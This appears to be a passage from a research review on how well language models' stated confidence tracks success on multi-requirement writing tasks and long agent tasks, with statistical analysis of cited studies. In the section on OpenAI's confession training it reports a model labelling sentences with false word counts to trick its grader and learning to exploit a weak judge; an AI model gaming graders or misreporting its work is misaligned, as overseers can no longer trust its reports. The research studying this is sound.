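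Random variation also contributes. If, over many attempts, a model gave its most common answer 80% of the time on each step and 64% of the time on the full question, it would satisfy the product rule exactly. With only sixteen answers to each, however, the measured deviation would still average about 0.13, half of what Matta and colleagues found. Measured confidence would also be higher on the full question than on the second step about a tenth of the time. The researchers argue that sampling noise doesn't explain their results, because they found more inconsistency with sixteen answers than with four. But they were comparing differently worded versions of one question, so this doesn't settle how much noise there is in the product-rule test.

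Sampling may also fail to reflect what a model believes. Matta and colleagues state as an assumption that it does, and say that inconsistent sampled probabilities could mean either that the model's beliefs are incoherent or that the samples misrepresent them. The assumption has some support for base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) found that sampling-based confidence was remarkably well calibrated in these models. The paper attributes this to the training objective, which rewards accurate predictions of text. If a model put 70% on answers that were right 60% of the time, it could improve its predictions by shifting some probability away from them, so training should remove the error.

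That works only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer. Long reasoning makes this harder, and Nakkiran and colleagues found that both step-by-step reasoning and instruction tuning by reinforcement learning broke the calibration. Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking has had such training and reasons before it answers, so the assumption is least safe for this kind of model. Matta and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which shifts probability toward the likelier words. In a choice between two words, it turns 60% against 40% into 69% against 31%.

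### Reasoning and preference training

Matta and colleagues also tested nine other models, all smaller or older than today's leading ones, on up to 200 questions per task. They report product-rule results for five, whose average deviations ranged from 0.244 to 0.320. Their standard errors for comparing the full question with the second step imply that only 14 to 40 questions per model were usable, perhaps because the researchers excluded answers in which a model declined to respond or ran out of space. The models were more confident in the full question on 14% to 40% of these questions, but the 14% is two questions out of fourteen.

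Asking Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model from Meta, to think step by step reduced its deviation from 0.244 to 0.144. With about 35 questions in each condition, this drop is roughly twice its standard error, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Calibration also improved, from 0.271 to 0.212, so the smaller deviation is probably not just a result of saturation.

The other comparison concerns preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that people prefer. Nemotron, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with additional preference training, deviated 15% more than the Llama model without it. That would be a rise from about 0.286 to 0.329, which is smaller than the standard error of the difference. The baseline model is also unclear, because the text names Llama 3.1 but quotes calibration and AUROC figures that match those listed for Llama 3.3. The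 evidence that preference training harms coherence is therefore very weak.

### Whether confidence in the whole is too high

*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on whether confidence in the whole is above or below the product, which an absolute deviation doesn't show. Sun, Li and colleagues gave five models 10,000 yes-or-no questions that required combining facts from Wikipedia's database. After answering, the model stated separate probabilities that its answer, the facts behind it and its reasoning were correct. For every model, average confidence in the answer was 5 to 9 percentage points higher than the product of the other two figures.

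GPT-4o's average confidence in its answers was about 94%, while the product of its confidence in the facts and its confidence in the reasoning was about 88%. Sun and colleagues see this as a conjunction bias, but a yes-or-no answer can be right by luck. If a mistake in the facts or reasoning still leaves an even chance of the right answer, a coherent model's confidence in the answer should be 88% plus half of the remaining 12%, or 94%. So GPT-4o's figures may be coherent on average. But a saturated model, which gives about 94% whatever it is asked, would produce the same figures, since 0.94 × 0.94 is 0.88.

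The study is more informative about the other possible fault, which is that a model judges each part too favourably. GPT-4o's confidence in its answers exceeded its accuracy by 30 points, and replacing that confidence with the product of its confidence in the parts would still leave an excess of 24. For OpenAI's o1, the excess would fall from 22 points to 17. In all five models, multiplying removed less than a third of the overconfidence, so most of it was already in the figures for the parts.

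In *Fact-Level Confidence Calibration and Self-Correction*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied longer answers containing many facts. They compared the stated confidence of five models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, in a whole answer with their stated confidence in each fact in it. The averages were 0.857 for the whole and 0.818 for the facts on one dataset, and 0.874 and 0.807 on another. Confidence in the whole tended to resemble confidence in the most certain fact, even though the chance that every fact is right can't exceed the chance that the least certain one is.

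These models may have been consistent, because they were asked how accurate the response was, which could mean the share of its facts that are correct. Unless a question about joint success specifies that every requirement must be met, the model may report something closer to an average.

### What a full test would need

No preprint published by early December 2026 appears to have varied the number of requirements while asking a model for its confidence in each one and in all of them together. There also seems to be no equivalent study under another name, such as confidence that several answers are all correct. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) has the most similar design. It varied the number of valid answers to a question from one to six, but any one of them was enough, so having more made the task easier. As the number of valid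 answers increased, accuracy rose but confidence fell.

A full test could use the tasks from Harada and colleagues and from Vasileva, which have up to ten or twelve requirements that a program can check. A researcher could take one writing task and add requirements one at a time, from 1 to 12, having the model write a new answer each time. After each answer, the researcher would ask the model for the probability that the answer meets each requirement and, separately, the probability that it meets all of them. With a single requirement, the two questions are the same, so any difference between the replies would show the effect of wording.

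The results are easiest to read on a logarithmic scale. If each added requirement multiplies the probability of meeting them all by 0.90, the natural logarithm of that probability falls in a straight line, by 0.105 per requirement. The table shows what different models would report if this were the true rate. The model that combines its confidences incorrectly follows the anchoring rule from the research on people, and moves only halfway from its confidence in one part to the product of its confidences in all the parts.

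| Model | Confidence in each part | Slope of the product of those figures | Slope of stated joint confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.90 | −0.105 | −0.105 |
| Combines the parts wrongly | 0.90 | −0.105 | about −0.04 |
| Judges each part too favourably | 0.99 | −0.010 | −0.010 |
| Saturated | 0.97 | −0.030 | 0 |

If a model averaged its confidence in the parts, its joint confidence would have a flat slope, as a saturated model's does. To tell the two apart, the test would need both easy requirements, such as avoiding a word, and hard ones, such as an exact word count. A saturated model would give nearly the same figure for both kinds, unlike one that averages.

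The right slope varies a lot between models. In tests by Harada and colleagues, joint success fell by about 7% with each added requirement for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by about 35% for Qwen2.5-72B. These figures are averages, since the line may not be straight. It steepens when requirements are harder to meet alongside others, as they were for Qwen, and flattens when failures tend to occur together. A fair test therefore compares stated joint confidence with the success rate at each number of requirements. Researchers should average the stated figures before taking logarithms, because the logarithm of a 0% answer is undefined.

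The researcher could also ask the model for the probability that the answer meets each requirement *given* that it meets all the earlier ones. If the model is coherent, these probabilities should multiply to exactly its stated confidence that the answer meets every requirement, even when failures tend to occur together.

Without these conditional questions, testing one writing task at each number of requirements from 1 to 12 would take 12 answers and 90 requests for confidence. The 216 writing tasks that Harada and colleagues used would take about 19,000 such requests per model, each answered with only one number.

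## How well models check their own answers against a list of requirements

After writing an answer, a model can base its confidence on a check of each requirement, not only on how often it usually succeeds. The more unmet requirements such a check would catch, the more the model's confidence should rise when everything passes. In the published tests, models overlooked many unmet requirements, so a lot of doubt can remain even after an answer passes every check.

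### What a pass is worth

Suppose a model meets a certain requirement 90% of the time, and its check passes 95% of the answers that meet the requirement and 50% of those that miss it. Out of 1,000 answers, 900 meet the requirement, and 855 of these pass. The other 100 miss it, and 50 of these pass too. Since 855 of the 905 passing answers meet the requirement, a pass should raise the model's confidence from 0.90 to about 0.945, which cuts the original doubt by a little under half.

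If the task has ten such requirements and everything is independent, passing all ten checks justifies a joint confidence of 0.945^10, or 0.57. That is higher than the 0.35 justified before checking, but not much better than a coin toss. The table shows how the result changes with the share of missed requirements that the checks fail to catch.

| Missed requirements that pass the check | Confidence in one requirement after a pass | Confidence in all ten after ten passes | Answers that get ten passes |
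|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (a useless check) | 0.900 | 0.35 | 60% |
| 50% | 0.945 | 0.57 | 37% |
| 20% | 0.977 | 0.79 | 26% |
| 10% | 0.988 | 0.89 | 23% |
| 5% | 0.994 | 0.94 | 22% |

Catching missed requirements matters much more here than avoiding false alarms. Even if the check in the second row never rejected good work, ten passes would justify a confidence of only 0.58. But false alarms do matter when a requirement fails the check. In the example, 45 of the 95 answers that fail actually meet the requirement, so a model that rewrites whatever fails will often rewrite text that was fine.

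Real lists mix easy requirements with hard ones, and the hard ones limit how much confidence a full set of passes can justify. When Harada and colleagues gave GPT-4o one requirement at a time, it always avoided commas when asked to, but it used a letter the required number of times in only 62% of answers. With the same check, a pass on the letter count raises the probability that the count is right from 0.62 to 0.76. Confidence that the answer meets every requirement can't exceed 0.76, even if all the others pass. The check is probably less accurate than average on this requirement, since a model that loses count while writing may well lose count while checking.

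The figure of 0.57 can also be too low. In the earlier example, the model meets each requirement 99% of the time on easy tasks and 81% on hard ones. Ten passes are then also evidence that the task was easy, so the right joint confidence is 0.76. Clustered mistakes in the check lower the right confidence. If the model checks perfectly half the time and otherwise passes every requirement regardless, the joint confidence after ten passes should be 0.52.

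Checking twice helps only if the second check makes different mistakes. An independent second pass on every requirement would raise the figure from 0.57 to 0.74. But a model that miscounts the sentences in a text will probably miscount them again, and then the second pass adds almost nothing.

### GPT-4o as a judge

Harada and colleagues had GPT-4o judge answers to their writing tasks and compared its judgments with the results from their marking programs. The table also gives the fifth or tenth root of each share, which is the rate per requirement that would produce that share if the requirements were independent.

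| | 5 requirements | 10 requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that met every requirement | 57.4% | 21.3% |
| Answers that GPT-4o passed | 81.5% | 65.7% |
| Implied rate per requirement, from the programs | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Implied rate per requirement, from GPT-4o | 0.96 | 0.96 |

GPT-4o passed fewer answers when the list was longer, so its verdicts weren't saturated. Its pass rates at both lengths were what they would be if each requirement had a 96% chance of being met. The actual chance was lower than that at five requirements, and lower still at ten. Between five and ten requirements, the share of answers that GPT-4o passed shrank by about 4% for each added requirement, while the share that actually met every requirement shrank by about 18%. The gap between the two shares therefore grew from 24 percentage points to 44.

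With ten requirements, GPT-4o passed 65.7% of answers, but only 21.3% met every requirement. Even if it passed all of those, the remaining 44.4 percentage points were failures, so at most 32% of the answers it passed met the whole list. With five requirements, the limit is 70%. At both lengths, GPT-4o passed at least 56% of the answers that missed one or more requirements.

Harada and colleagues don't say whether GPT-4o judged each requirement separately or gave one verdict on the whole answer, so the fall from 81.5% to 65.7% can be interpreted in two ways. If GPT-4o judged the requirements separately, the researchers combined its judgments, and the fall doesn't show whether GPT-4o itself takes the length of a list into account. If it gave one verdict, it became stricter as lists grew, but far less than it should have.

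They also don't say which model wrote the answers. The marking programs' scores match GPT-4o's results on these tasks and no other model's, so GPT-4o was probably judging its own answers. Without its verdicts on another model's answers, we can't tell whether it is lenient only towards its own work or in general.

Some of the misses in these tasks are hard to see, such as a letter that appears five times instead of six, but others are easy to see. In one example from the paper, GPT-4o was asked for a blog post with exactly two bullet points and wrote one with at least four. Later models probably catch more misses, but the same arithmetic applies to any judge that fails to catch some.

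### One verdict on the whole list

A model may think about the requirements before it writes, but this is different from checking the result. Harada and colleagues print part of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about the same blog post. The model goes through the five requirements in turn, collects words containing the letter "m", and concludes that its plan "should meet all requirements" before writing any of the post.

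In a clearer example from *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a user asks for a hotel advertisement without commas and wants the request repeated first. Both requirements appear in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning, along with a note that the answer should avoid commas. But the answer includes a sentence with a comma, copied from the request.

The researchers tried to correct such mistakes by having models check their own answers. After a model had reasoned and answered, they gave it the request, its reasoning and its answer, and told it to state "Yes" or "No" on whether the answer met every requirement. The model then had to repeat the answer unchanged if it had said yes, or revise it if it had said no.

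When models took a second look at their answers, 11 of 14 met a larger share of the requirements on IFEval, a test with one to three simple requirements per request. On ComplexBench, where requirements can depend on one another, the second look lowered the share for 10 of 14. DeepSeek-V3's share rose from 84.3% to 88.3% on IFEval and fell from 71.1% to 65.2% on ComplexBench. Some of the smallest models did worse on both tests after the second look.

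If a model follows these directions, it leaves any answer it approves unchanged. The losses on ComplexBench must then come from answers that the model rejected and revised. It may have rejected good answers, as a check with even a few false alarms will, or it may have rightly rejected bad answers and then made them worse. Only the final answers are scored, so the scores can't distinguish between these explanations. (ComplexBench also exaggerates the losses, since missing one requirement automatically fails every requirement that depends on it.) Improved answers wouldn't show that a model's verdicts are reliable either. Vasileva's self-correction runs raised joint success for two models out of three, but they don't establish how reliably those models judged their own answers.

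A single yes is also a poor basis for joint confidence because it looks the same for two requirements as for twenty. With the check from the opening example, passing every requirement justifies a confidence of 0.89 when there are two requirements but only 0.32 when there are twenty. Anyone reading the verdict has to know how reliable the check is and adjust their confidence for the number of requirements.

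### Checking requirements separately

The usual alternative is to ask about one requirement at a time. *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM* (Park, 2025) introduces Re5, a system that does this. Park argues that judging several requirements together lets errors about one affect the others. Re5 has a separate prompt for each kind of requirement, with scoring criteria and worked examples.

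Park makes an exception for length. Models count badly when the numbers are large, so a program counts the characters and the model only decides whether the count is in the required range. The model still does smaller counts itself, such as the number of items in a list. Using a program to check even some of the requirements can help a good deal. If a program checked five of the ten requirements in the opening example without error, ten passes would justify a joint confidence of 0.75 instead of 0.57.

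Re5 also edits only the parts of an answer that fail the check. Park found that regenerating the whole text often lost things the first draft had got right. In a run on 30,000 requests, 11,686 of the revised answers (39%) scored higher than the originals. Some of the other answers may have needed no changes. The scores come from the system's own evaluation, so any leniency in that evaluation would affect them too.

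Checking each requirement separately produces a list of verdicts that still have to be combined. Calling the answer a success because all ten checks passed treats each pass as certain, which turns a 0.57 probability of success into 1.

### Signals inside the model

A model's internal activity might contain information about its mistakes that its verdicts don't reflect. Researchers look for this information with *probes*, small classifiers trained to predict from that activity whether an answer meets a requirement.

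In *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) used probes of the model's internal state to predict, before it had written anything, whether its answer would meet its one requirement. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.88 on new tasks, but did about as well as chance on kinds of requirement they had not been trained on.

A companion study, *Do LLMs estimate uncertainty well in instruction-following?* (Heo, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), compared probes with the confidence that models state. On IFEval, the stated confidence of several small models was close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.53. When the researchers used answers that were easy to tell apart, stated confidence reached 0.64 to 0.71 and probes reached 0.72 to 0.79. When the mistakes were subtle, such as including only one of two required keywords, every method was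 weak, and probes reached only 0.51 to 0.58.

Subtle failures matter most when the list of requirements is long. An answer that meets nine of ten requirements is mostly right, like the text with one keyword missing. As models improve, more of their failures will be of this kind, and any measure based on the answer's overall quality will tend to miss them.

Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, trained probes on three small models to track the signal as the models wrote their answers. The probes covered nine kinds of requirement, from word counts to a formal tone. Probe accuracy was near 50% before the answer began, rose to between 85% and 95% during writing, and peaked at the marker that ends the answer. The researchers conclude that models monitor their compliance as they write and don't plan it in advance.

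The first half of that result seems to contradict Heo and colleagues, but the study's design may explain the difference. Many of the texts came from existing datasets or other sources rather than from the model, so its internal state before such a text can't contain information about whether the text will comply. A probe would be near chance at that point no matter how much the model plans its own answers.

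The high accuracy later on also calls for caution. Probes for character counts passed 90% in the first layers of the network, where the model has done very little processing, which suggests they may partly be detecting surface differences between the compliant and non-compliant examples. A probe that can tell the two sets of texts apart doesn't show that the model tracks its own mistakes.

Even a good probe would wrongly flag many answers when the list is long. Suppose it classifies both met and missed requirements correctly 90% of the time, and each of ten requirements has a 90% chance of being met, as before. If an answer passes all ten checks, the justified confidence that it meets every requirement is 0.88. But the probe would wrongly flag at least one requirement in 65% of the answers that meet all ten, and only 14% of all answers would pass every check.

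Rocchetti and Ferrara also found no general signal for "requirement met". A single probe trained on all nine kinds of requirement never reached the peak accuracy of the specialised probes, and removing the information it used from the model's activity barely affected most of those probes. If this holds for larger models, they may have no internal state that represents success on a whole list, in which case joint confidence would have to come from combining separate signals.

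*Attention Satisfies* (Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2024) tested a probe on factual questions with two requirements, such as naming a book by a certain author from a certain period. The probe estimates the probability that an answer meets each requirement from how strongly Llama 2 attends to the words that state it, then multiplies the two probabilities. The product distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as the probability the model assigned to its answer, and combining the two usually worked best.

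Unlike a single figure, the separate probabilities show which requirement is likely to have failed. But the comparison used AUROC, which measures only discrimination, so it doesn't show that multiplying gives the right level of joint confidence. Two requirements are also too few to reveal much about dependence.

### Confessions

Another approach is to train a model to report its own failures. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, another message asks it to list every instruction the answer should have followed, including implicit ones, judge whether the answer followed each one, and describe any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

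During training, a separate model scores the report for completeness and accuracy. This score never affects the reward for the answer, so admitting a failure does not lower that reward. Ordinary training gives one combined reward for an answer, so a model can earn more by hiding a failure if the judge is unlikely to spot it.

In one example, the user asks for a letter from a chef in which sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. In its reasoning, the model writes that exact counts are hard to ensure and that it will approximate them. It then labels each sentence "(12)" or "(18)", but the three sentences that OpenAI quotes have 11, 19 and 20 words. OpenAI describes the labels as a trick aimed at the grader. In its confession, the model marks the requirement to describe a sport as fulfilled and the word counts as not fulfilled.

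Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases on average. That is a share of all cases, including those where the model complied, so the share of violations that went unconfessed depends on how often the model broke instructions. It would be 8.8% if the model broke them in half of all cases, and 44% if it broke them in one case in ten.

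The same goes for how far to trust a report of full compliance. If half of all cases had violations and there were no false confessions, such a report would be wrong 8% of the time. That would be far more reliable than GPT-4o's verdicts on ten requirements. However, the figure may not apply to ordinary lists of requirements, because the tests were meant to elicit things like deliberate shortcuts, and a model has more information about a shortcut it took on purpose than about a comma it never noticed.

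Confession training also worked when the researchers used a weak judge that the model could fool. The model learned to exploit the judge in its main answers, so their true quality fell, but its confessions became more accurate. OpenAI argues that this happened because an honest account with evidence is usually easier to produce than a convincing false one. It calls the work a proof of concept that used little computation and data.

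### Mistakes the model doesn't notice

When the model didn't confess to a mistake, the cause was nearly always ambiguous instructions or a failure to notice the mistake. More honesty wouldn't fix unnoticed mistakes, because a model that wrongly judges its letter to have the right number of words will honestly report that it does.

In the opening example, the check passes half of all missed requirements. Suppose the model fails to notice 40% of its misses, and notices but conceals another 10%. If it honestly reported every miss it noticed, the check would pass 40% of misses, and the joint confidence justified by ten passes would rise from 0.57 to 0.63. If the model instead became better at noticing misses and honestly reported 90% of them, that confidence would be 0.89.

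Training a model to confess its mistakes might not make it much better at noticing them, because the model that scores the confessions can miss the same mistakes. OpenAI's method doesn't use labels for whether an answer actually complied, so if neither model notices that a sentence has one word too many, a confession that wrongly marks the requirement as met can earn as much reward as an accurate one.

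A model can allow for a mistake without finding it, though. If it is right about its sentence counts only half the time, it can report 50% confidence in them without knowing which sentence is wrong. A model can express this kind of doubt in the third part of OpenAI's report, and in the chef's letter example the model had already expressed it in its reasoning. It can't do so by marking each requirement with a tick or a cross, or by answering "Yes" for the whole list.

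## Confidence in tasks of many steps

An agent is a model that works by running commands, editing files or searching the web. Each step of its work builds on earlier ones, so an early mistake can make later steps more likely to fail. But the agent can also notice the mistake and repair it. A failed step therefore doesn't always mean a failed task, whereas a finished blog post fails if it misses any of its ten requirements.

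### A constant risk at every step

The simplest model ignores both effects. If each of T steps goes right with probability p, independently, and a single failure ruins the task, then

success = p^T.

The product baseline applies to steps as well as requirements. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing a task is p multiplied by itself once for each step, so doubling the number of steps squares the chance of success. When p is 0.99, an agent completes about 90% of ten-step tasks but only about 37% of hundred-step tasks.

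Repair can change this in different ways. If the agent catches half of its errors before they affect anything, the risk per step falls from 1% to 0.5%, and success still declines towards zero, but half as fast. Suppose instead that the agent never catches an error immediately but has a 5% chance at each later step of getting back on course, and that only its position at the end counts. Its chance of success then levels off at about 83% over a long task.

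| Steps | No repair | Half of errors caught immediately | 5% chance of recovery at each later step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 95% | 92% |
| 50 | 61% | 78% | 84% |
| 100 | 37% | 61% | 83% |
| 300 | 5% | 22% | 83% |

An agent that gives itself an 83% chance of completing a 300-step task could be right, even though multiplying the success rates of its steps gives 5%, because it may recover from some of its mistakes. On long tasks, the right confidence depends heavily on how well the agent does this.

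### How success falls with the length of a task

Steps are hard to count, since one agent may use five commands where another uses one. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured a task's length by the time a person would need for it and assumed a constant risk of failure per minute of that time. The chance of success then halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, which Ord calls the agent's half-life. If the half-life is one working day, the agent has a 50% chance of completing a one-day task and a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

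The data came from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the research organisation METR. The best agent at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed half of the tasks that take a person 59 minutes. If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, it would complete 80% of tasks that take a person 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes. Across models, tasks had to be four to six times shorter for the success rate to rise from 50% to 80%, compared with about three times shorter under constant risk. Ord thought the constant-risk model fitted well enough to suggest that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

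People did better on long tasks than constant risk predicts. They completed about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of those lasting twelve hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so the model predicts 0.4%. (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, because it halves the success rate each time the length doubles instead of squaring it.)

Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, dropped the constant rate in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. If h is the length at which an agent succeeds half the time, the curve is

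success = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

Risk is constant when k is 1. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people, so in both cases each extra minute adds less risk than the one before.

| Length of task | Constant risk | Agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| h/4 | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| h | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2h | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 4h | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 8h | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

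Under the new curve, agents are better at very long tasks than Ord first thought, and worse at short ones. The length of task they can complete with high reliability remains very uncertain. METR's own type of curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, and the two curves' estimates of the length of task that an agent can complete 99% of the time differ by a factor of twenty.

In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) points out that a curve like this doesn't show that an agent's risk of failure falls while it works. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 2% risk of failure per minute and the other half 0.2%. Success is then 59% on one-hour tasks and 44% on two-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant risk, success on two-hour tasks would be 59% squared, or 35%, so risk appears to fall with length even though it is constant within each task. Mixing easy and hard writing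 tasks has the same effect on joint success.

Zhao avoids this problem by comparing repeated attempts at the same task. Under constant risk, two attempts at a one-hour task should both succeed about as often as one attempt at a two-hour task, because the total risk is the same. In METR's data, both attempts succeeded more often than that. For a typical frontier model, the chance of two successes matched the chance of one success on a task only 1.3 to 1.4 times as long. This would mean that risk rises during a task, as it would if errors compounded, or that longer tasks are disproportionately hard for agents. But the estimates rest on several assumptions that can't be checked with the data. METR's newer release includes ten models with a half-success length of at least 100 minutes. When Zhao kept only the tasks with times measured on people, the effect was no longer statistically clear for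 any of these models.

Someone who knows only the length of a task can use the overall curve to set their confidence. Halfway through the task, an agent's confidence should also depend on evidence about whether its earlier steps were correct. On a hundred-step task with a 1% risk of error per step and no repair, its confidence should start at 37% and rise to 61% after fifty steps confirmed to be correct. Without evidence of whether those steps were correct, it should stay at 37%.

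### Estimates before, during and after the work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) asked models for their chances of success at each of these stages. It used 100 real software problems from SWE-bench Pro, whose solutions change 107 lines of code on average. One agent did the work, and separate agents built on the same model estimated its chance of success. Before the work, the estimating agents saw only the task and the existing code. During the work they read the record of the attempt so far, and afterwards they saw the finished patch. They could read files but not run code. The table shows the average estimates.

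| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three-quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, when told to look for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

If the estimates were calibrated at every stage, their average would stay equal to the actual success rate. As evidence came in, estimates would rise for attempts that were going to succeed and fall for the others. In the experiment, the averages fell by 20 points or more between the first quarter and the third, and estimates fell for both successful and failed attempts. Kaddour and colleagues call this "cold feet". Claude's estimates fell more on attempts that succeeded (46 points) than on those that failed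 (38 points).

Claude's average confidence then jumped from 17% to 61% once the patch was finished. The agent that judged unfinished work read through the attempt, including any false starts, and the researchers asked it about signs of confusion. A separate agent reviewed the finished work and saw only the patch, which can look tidy and plausible even if it is wrong. So the jump probably came more from what the researchers showed the model and asked it than from anything it learned in the last quarter of the work.

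Seeing the patch didn't help the models tell successes from failures. Their AUROCs were 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64 before the work and 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55 after it, although with only 100 tasks these differences could be due to chance. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work, the model gave a 45% chance of success and named the main risk, which was not knowing the exact name of an internal setting. After seeing the patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

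Asking the reviewer to find bugs, instead of asking whether the patch was correct, lowered its estimates of the chance that the patch was correct by 12 to 15 percentage points. On a task about a missing search field, the ordinary reviewer gave a small, sensible-looking change an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer found that another part of the program would still leave the field out and gave the change 25%, and the patch did fail. The bug-hunting review cost about twice as much, at $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

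The bug-finding prompt lowered GPT's estimates by 11 points on good patches and 12 on bad ones, so it appears to have made the model less confident without helping it tell the two apart. Simple recalibration, which uses a fitted curve to convert each stated figure into a success rate, reduced GPT's calibration error to 0.01, while the prompt left it at 0.30. But with an AUROC of 0.58, the recalibrated figures must mostly be close to GPT's overall success rate of 35%, so they would be right on average but of little use for deciding which patches to reject. The prompt lowered Gemini's and Claude's estimates more on bad patches than on good ones (18 points against 5 for Gemini, 16 against 8 for Claude). This suggests a real gain in discrimination, but neither difference is statistically significant.

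Consulting several models did not guard against overconfidence. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work on whether the task would succeed, but they were right in only 13% of those cases. A bias towards a model's own work does not explain the overconfidence either. On a subset of 25 tasks, both GPT and Gemini gave higher estimates to GPT's patches than to Gemini's.

### Asking the agent as it works

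Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, had ten OpenAI and Claude models work on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier collection of software problems. After every tool call, each model stated the probability that it would eventually succeed. All ten were overconfident. The researchers expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task, but the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became substantially less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

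The Sonnet models' estimates were informative early on, when their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would go on to solve, which raised their AUROC. Their confidence then gradually rose on the failures too, and by the later steps their AUROC was below where it had started. Claude Opus 4.5 showed the opposite tendency and lost confidence. The models and tasks differ, and so do the models' roles. An agent describing its own progress may be more hopeful than a second agent reading the transcript.

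These estimates seem to affect what models do. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, chosen so that each model could complete half of them. Even after seeing their own failures, all the models put their average chance of success above one half. The models accepted or declined contracts roughly rationally given those estimates, so their losses came mainly from overestimating their chances.

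### A clear signal at the end of a search

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, got a much better result from models doing deep research, in which an agent searches the web for the answer to a difficult question. Five open-weight models attempted 646 questions eight times each, taking 14 to 32 steps on average, and gave a confidence figure at every step. Confidence at the last step separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. None of the signals the researchers tried, including the probabilities the models assigned to their own words, exceeded 0.60 halfway through or reached 0.70 nine-tenths of the way through.

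The researchers' explanation is that agents change their approach during a search. In one example, the model had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searched first for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for laureates' schools, then for both together, while its confidence fell from 70% to 55%. The next page it opened was about Francis L. Bartels, the correct answer, and its final confidence was 95%. The earlier confidence levels applied to searches that the model later abandoned. On BrowseComp, the hardest of the three sets of search questions, 87% of attempts included at least one change of approach, and the average was 8.5 changes.

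When Li and colleagues divided one model's BrowseComp questions by difficulty, AUROC rose after the last change of course in every group, for instance from 0.54 to 0.82 on questions of medium difficulty. This suggests that difficulty alone does not explain the weak early signal, even though hard questions cause more changes of course.

The main prompt asked how likely the current *step* was to find valuable information, and a search can do that even in an attempt that ends in failure. This wording alone doesn't explain the weak ranking at halfway, because two other prompts that asked about the final answer gave the same pattern on one of the models. But it may make the average confidence of 77% at halfway a poor comparison with the success rate of 31%, since one is about the step and the other is about the final answer. The two are probably more comparable at the end, when average confidence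 was 65%, still 34 points too high.

### Reconciling the two results

A model's confidence can rank its answers well and still be too high. Suppose a model succeeds on 31% of questions and states 95% confidence for every success and 52% for every failure. Its average confidence is 65%, about what Li and colleagues found at the end, and its AUROC is a perfect 1. Users could choose which answers to trust by comparing their confidence figures, but they would be misled if they took 52% at face value. So the high levels in both studies are compatible, and only the ranking needs explaining.

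The difference in ranking is too large to be explained by Kaddour and colleagues' small sample, since even the upper end of their uncertainty range for GPT's final estimates was 0.70. A more likely explanation is the evidence available at the end of the task. An obscure headmaster is hard to find but easy to check against the clues in the question. A patch, however, has to pass tests that its reviewer can't see, and the reviewers in that study couldn't run the code at all.

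Confidence can still predict success when a task involves coding. Li and colleagues also tested three models on TerminalBench, where agents carry out tasks by typing commands and reading the output. AUROC was 0.79 to 0.87 at the end and 0.66 to 0.78 midway, and the midway figures were higher than in deep research. Agents changed course less often on TerminalBench, perhaps because commands alter files and are harder to abandon than a web search. An early estimate is therefore more informative when the agent is committed to its approach, and a late one when the agent has been able to test its result.

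### Whether agents fail to multiply

None of these results shows that agents combine the chances of their steps incorrectly. Kaddour and colleagues asked only about whole tasks. If a task has twenty independent steps and mistakes can't be repaired, GPT's 35% success rate corresponds to a 94.9% chance of success per step, and its stated confidence of 73% corresponds to 98.4%. A model that overestimated the chance of success at each step by 3.5 percentage points and multiplied correctly would therefore be as overconfident as GPT was. GPT may also not have based its confidence on individual steps at all. In the dark-mode task, most of the risk came from one unfamiliar name, so multiplying the chances of the steps would have made little difference.

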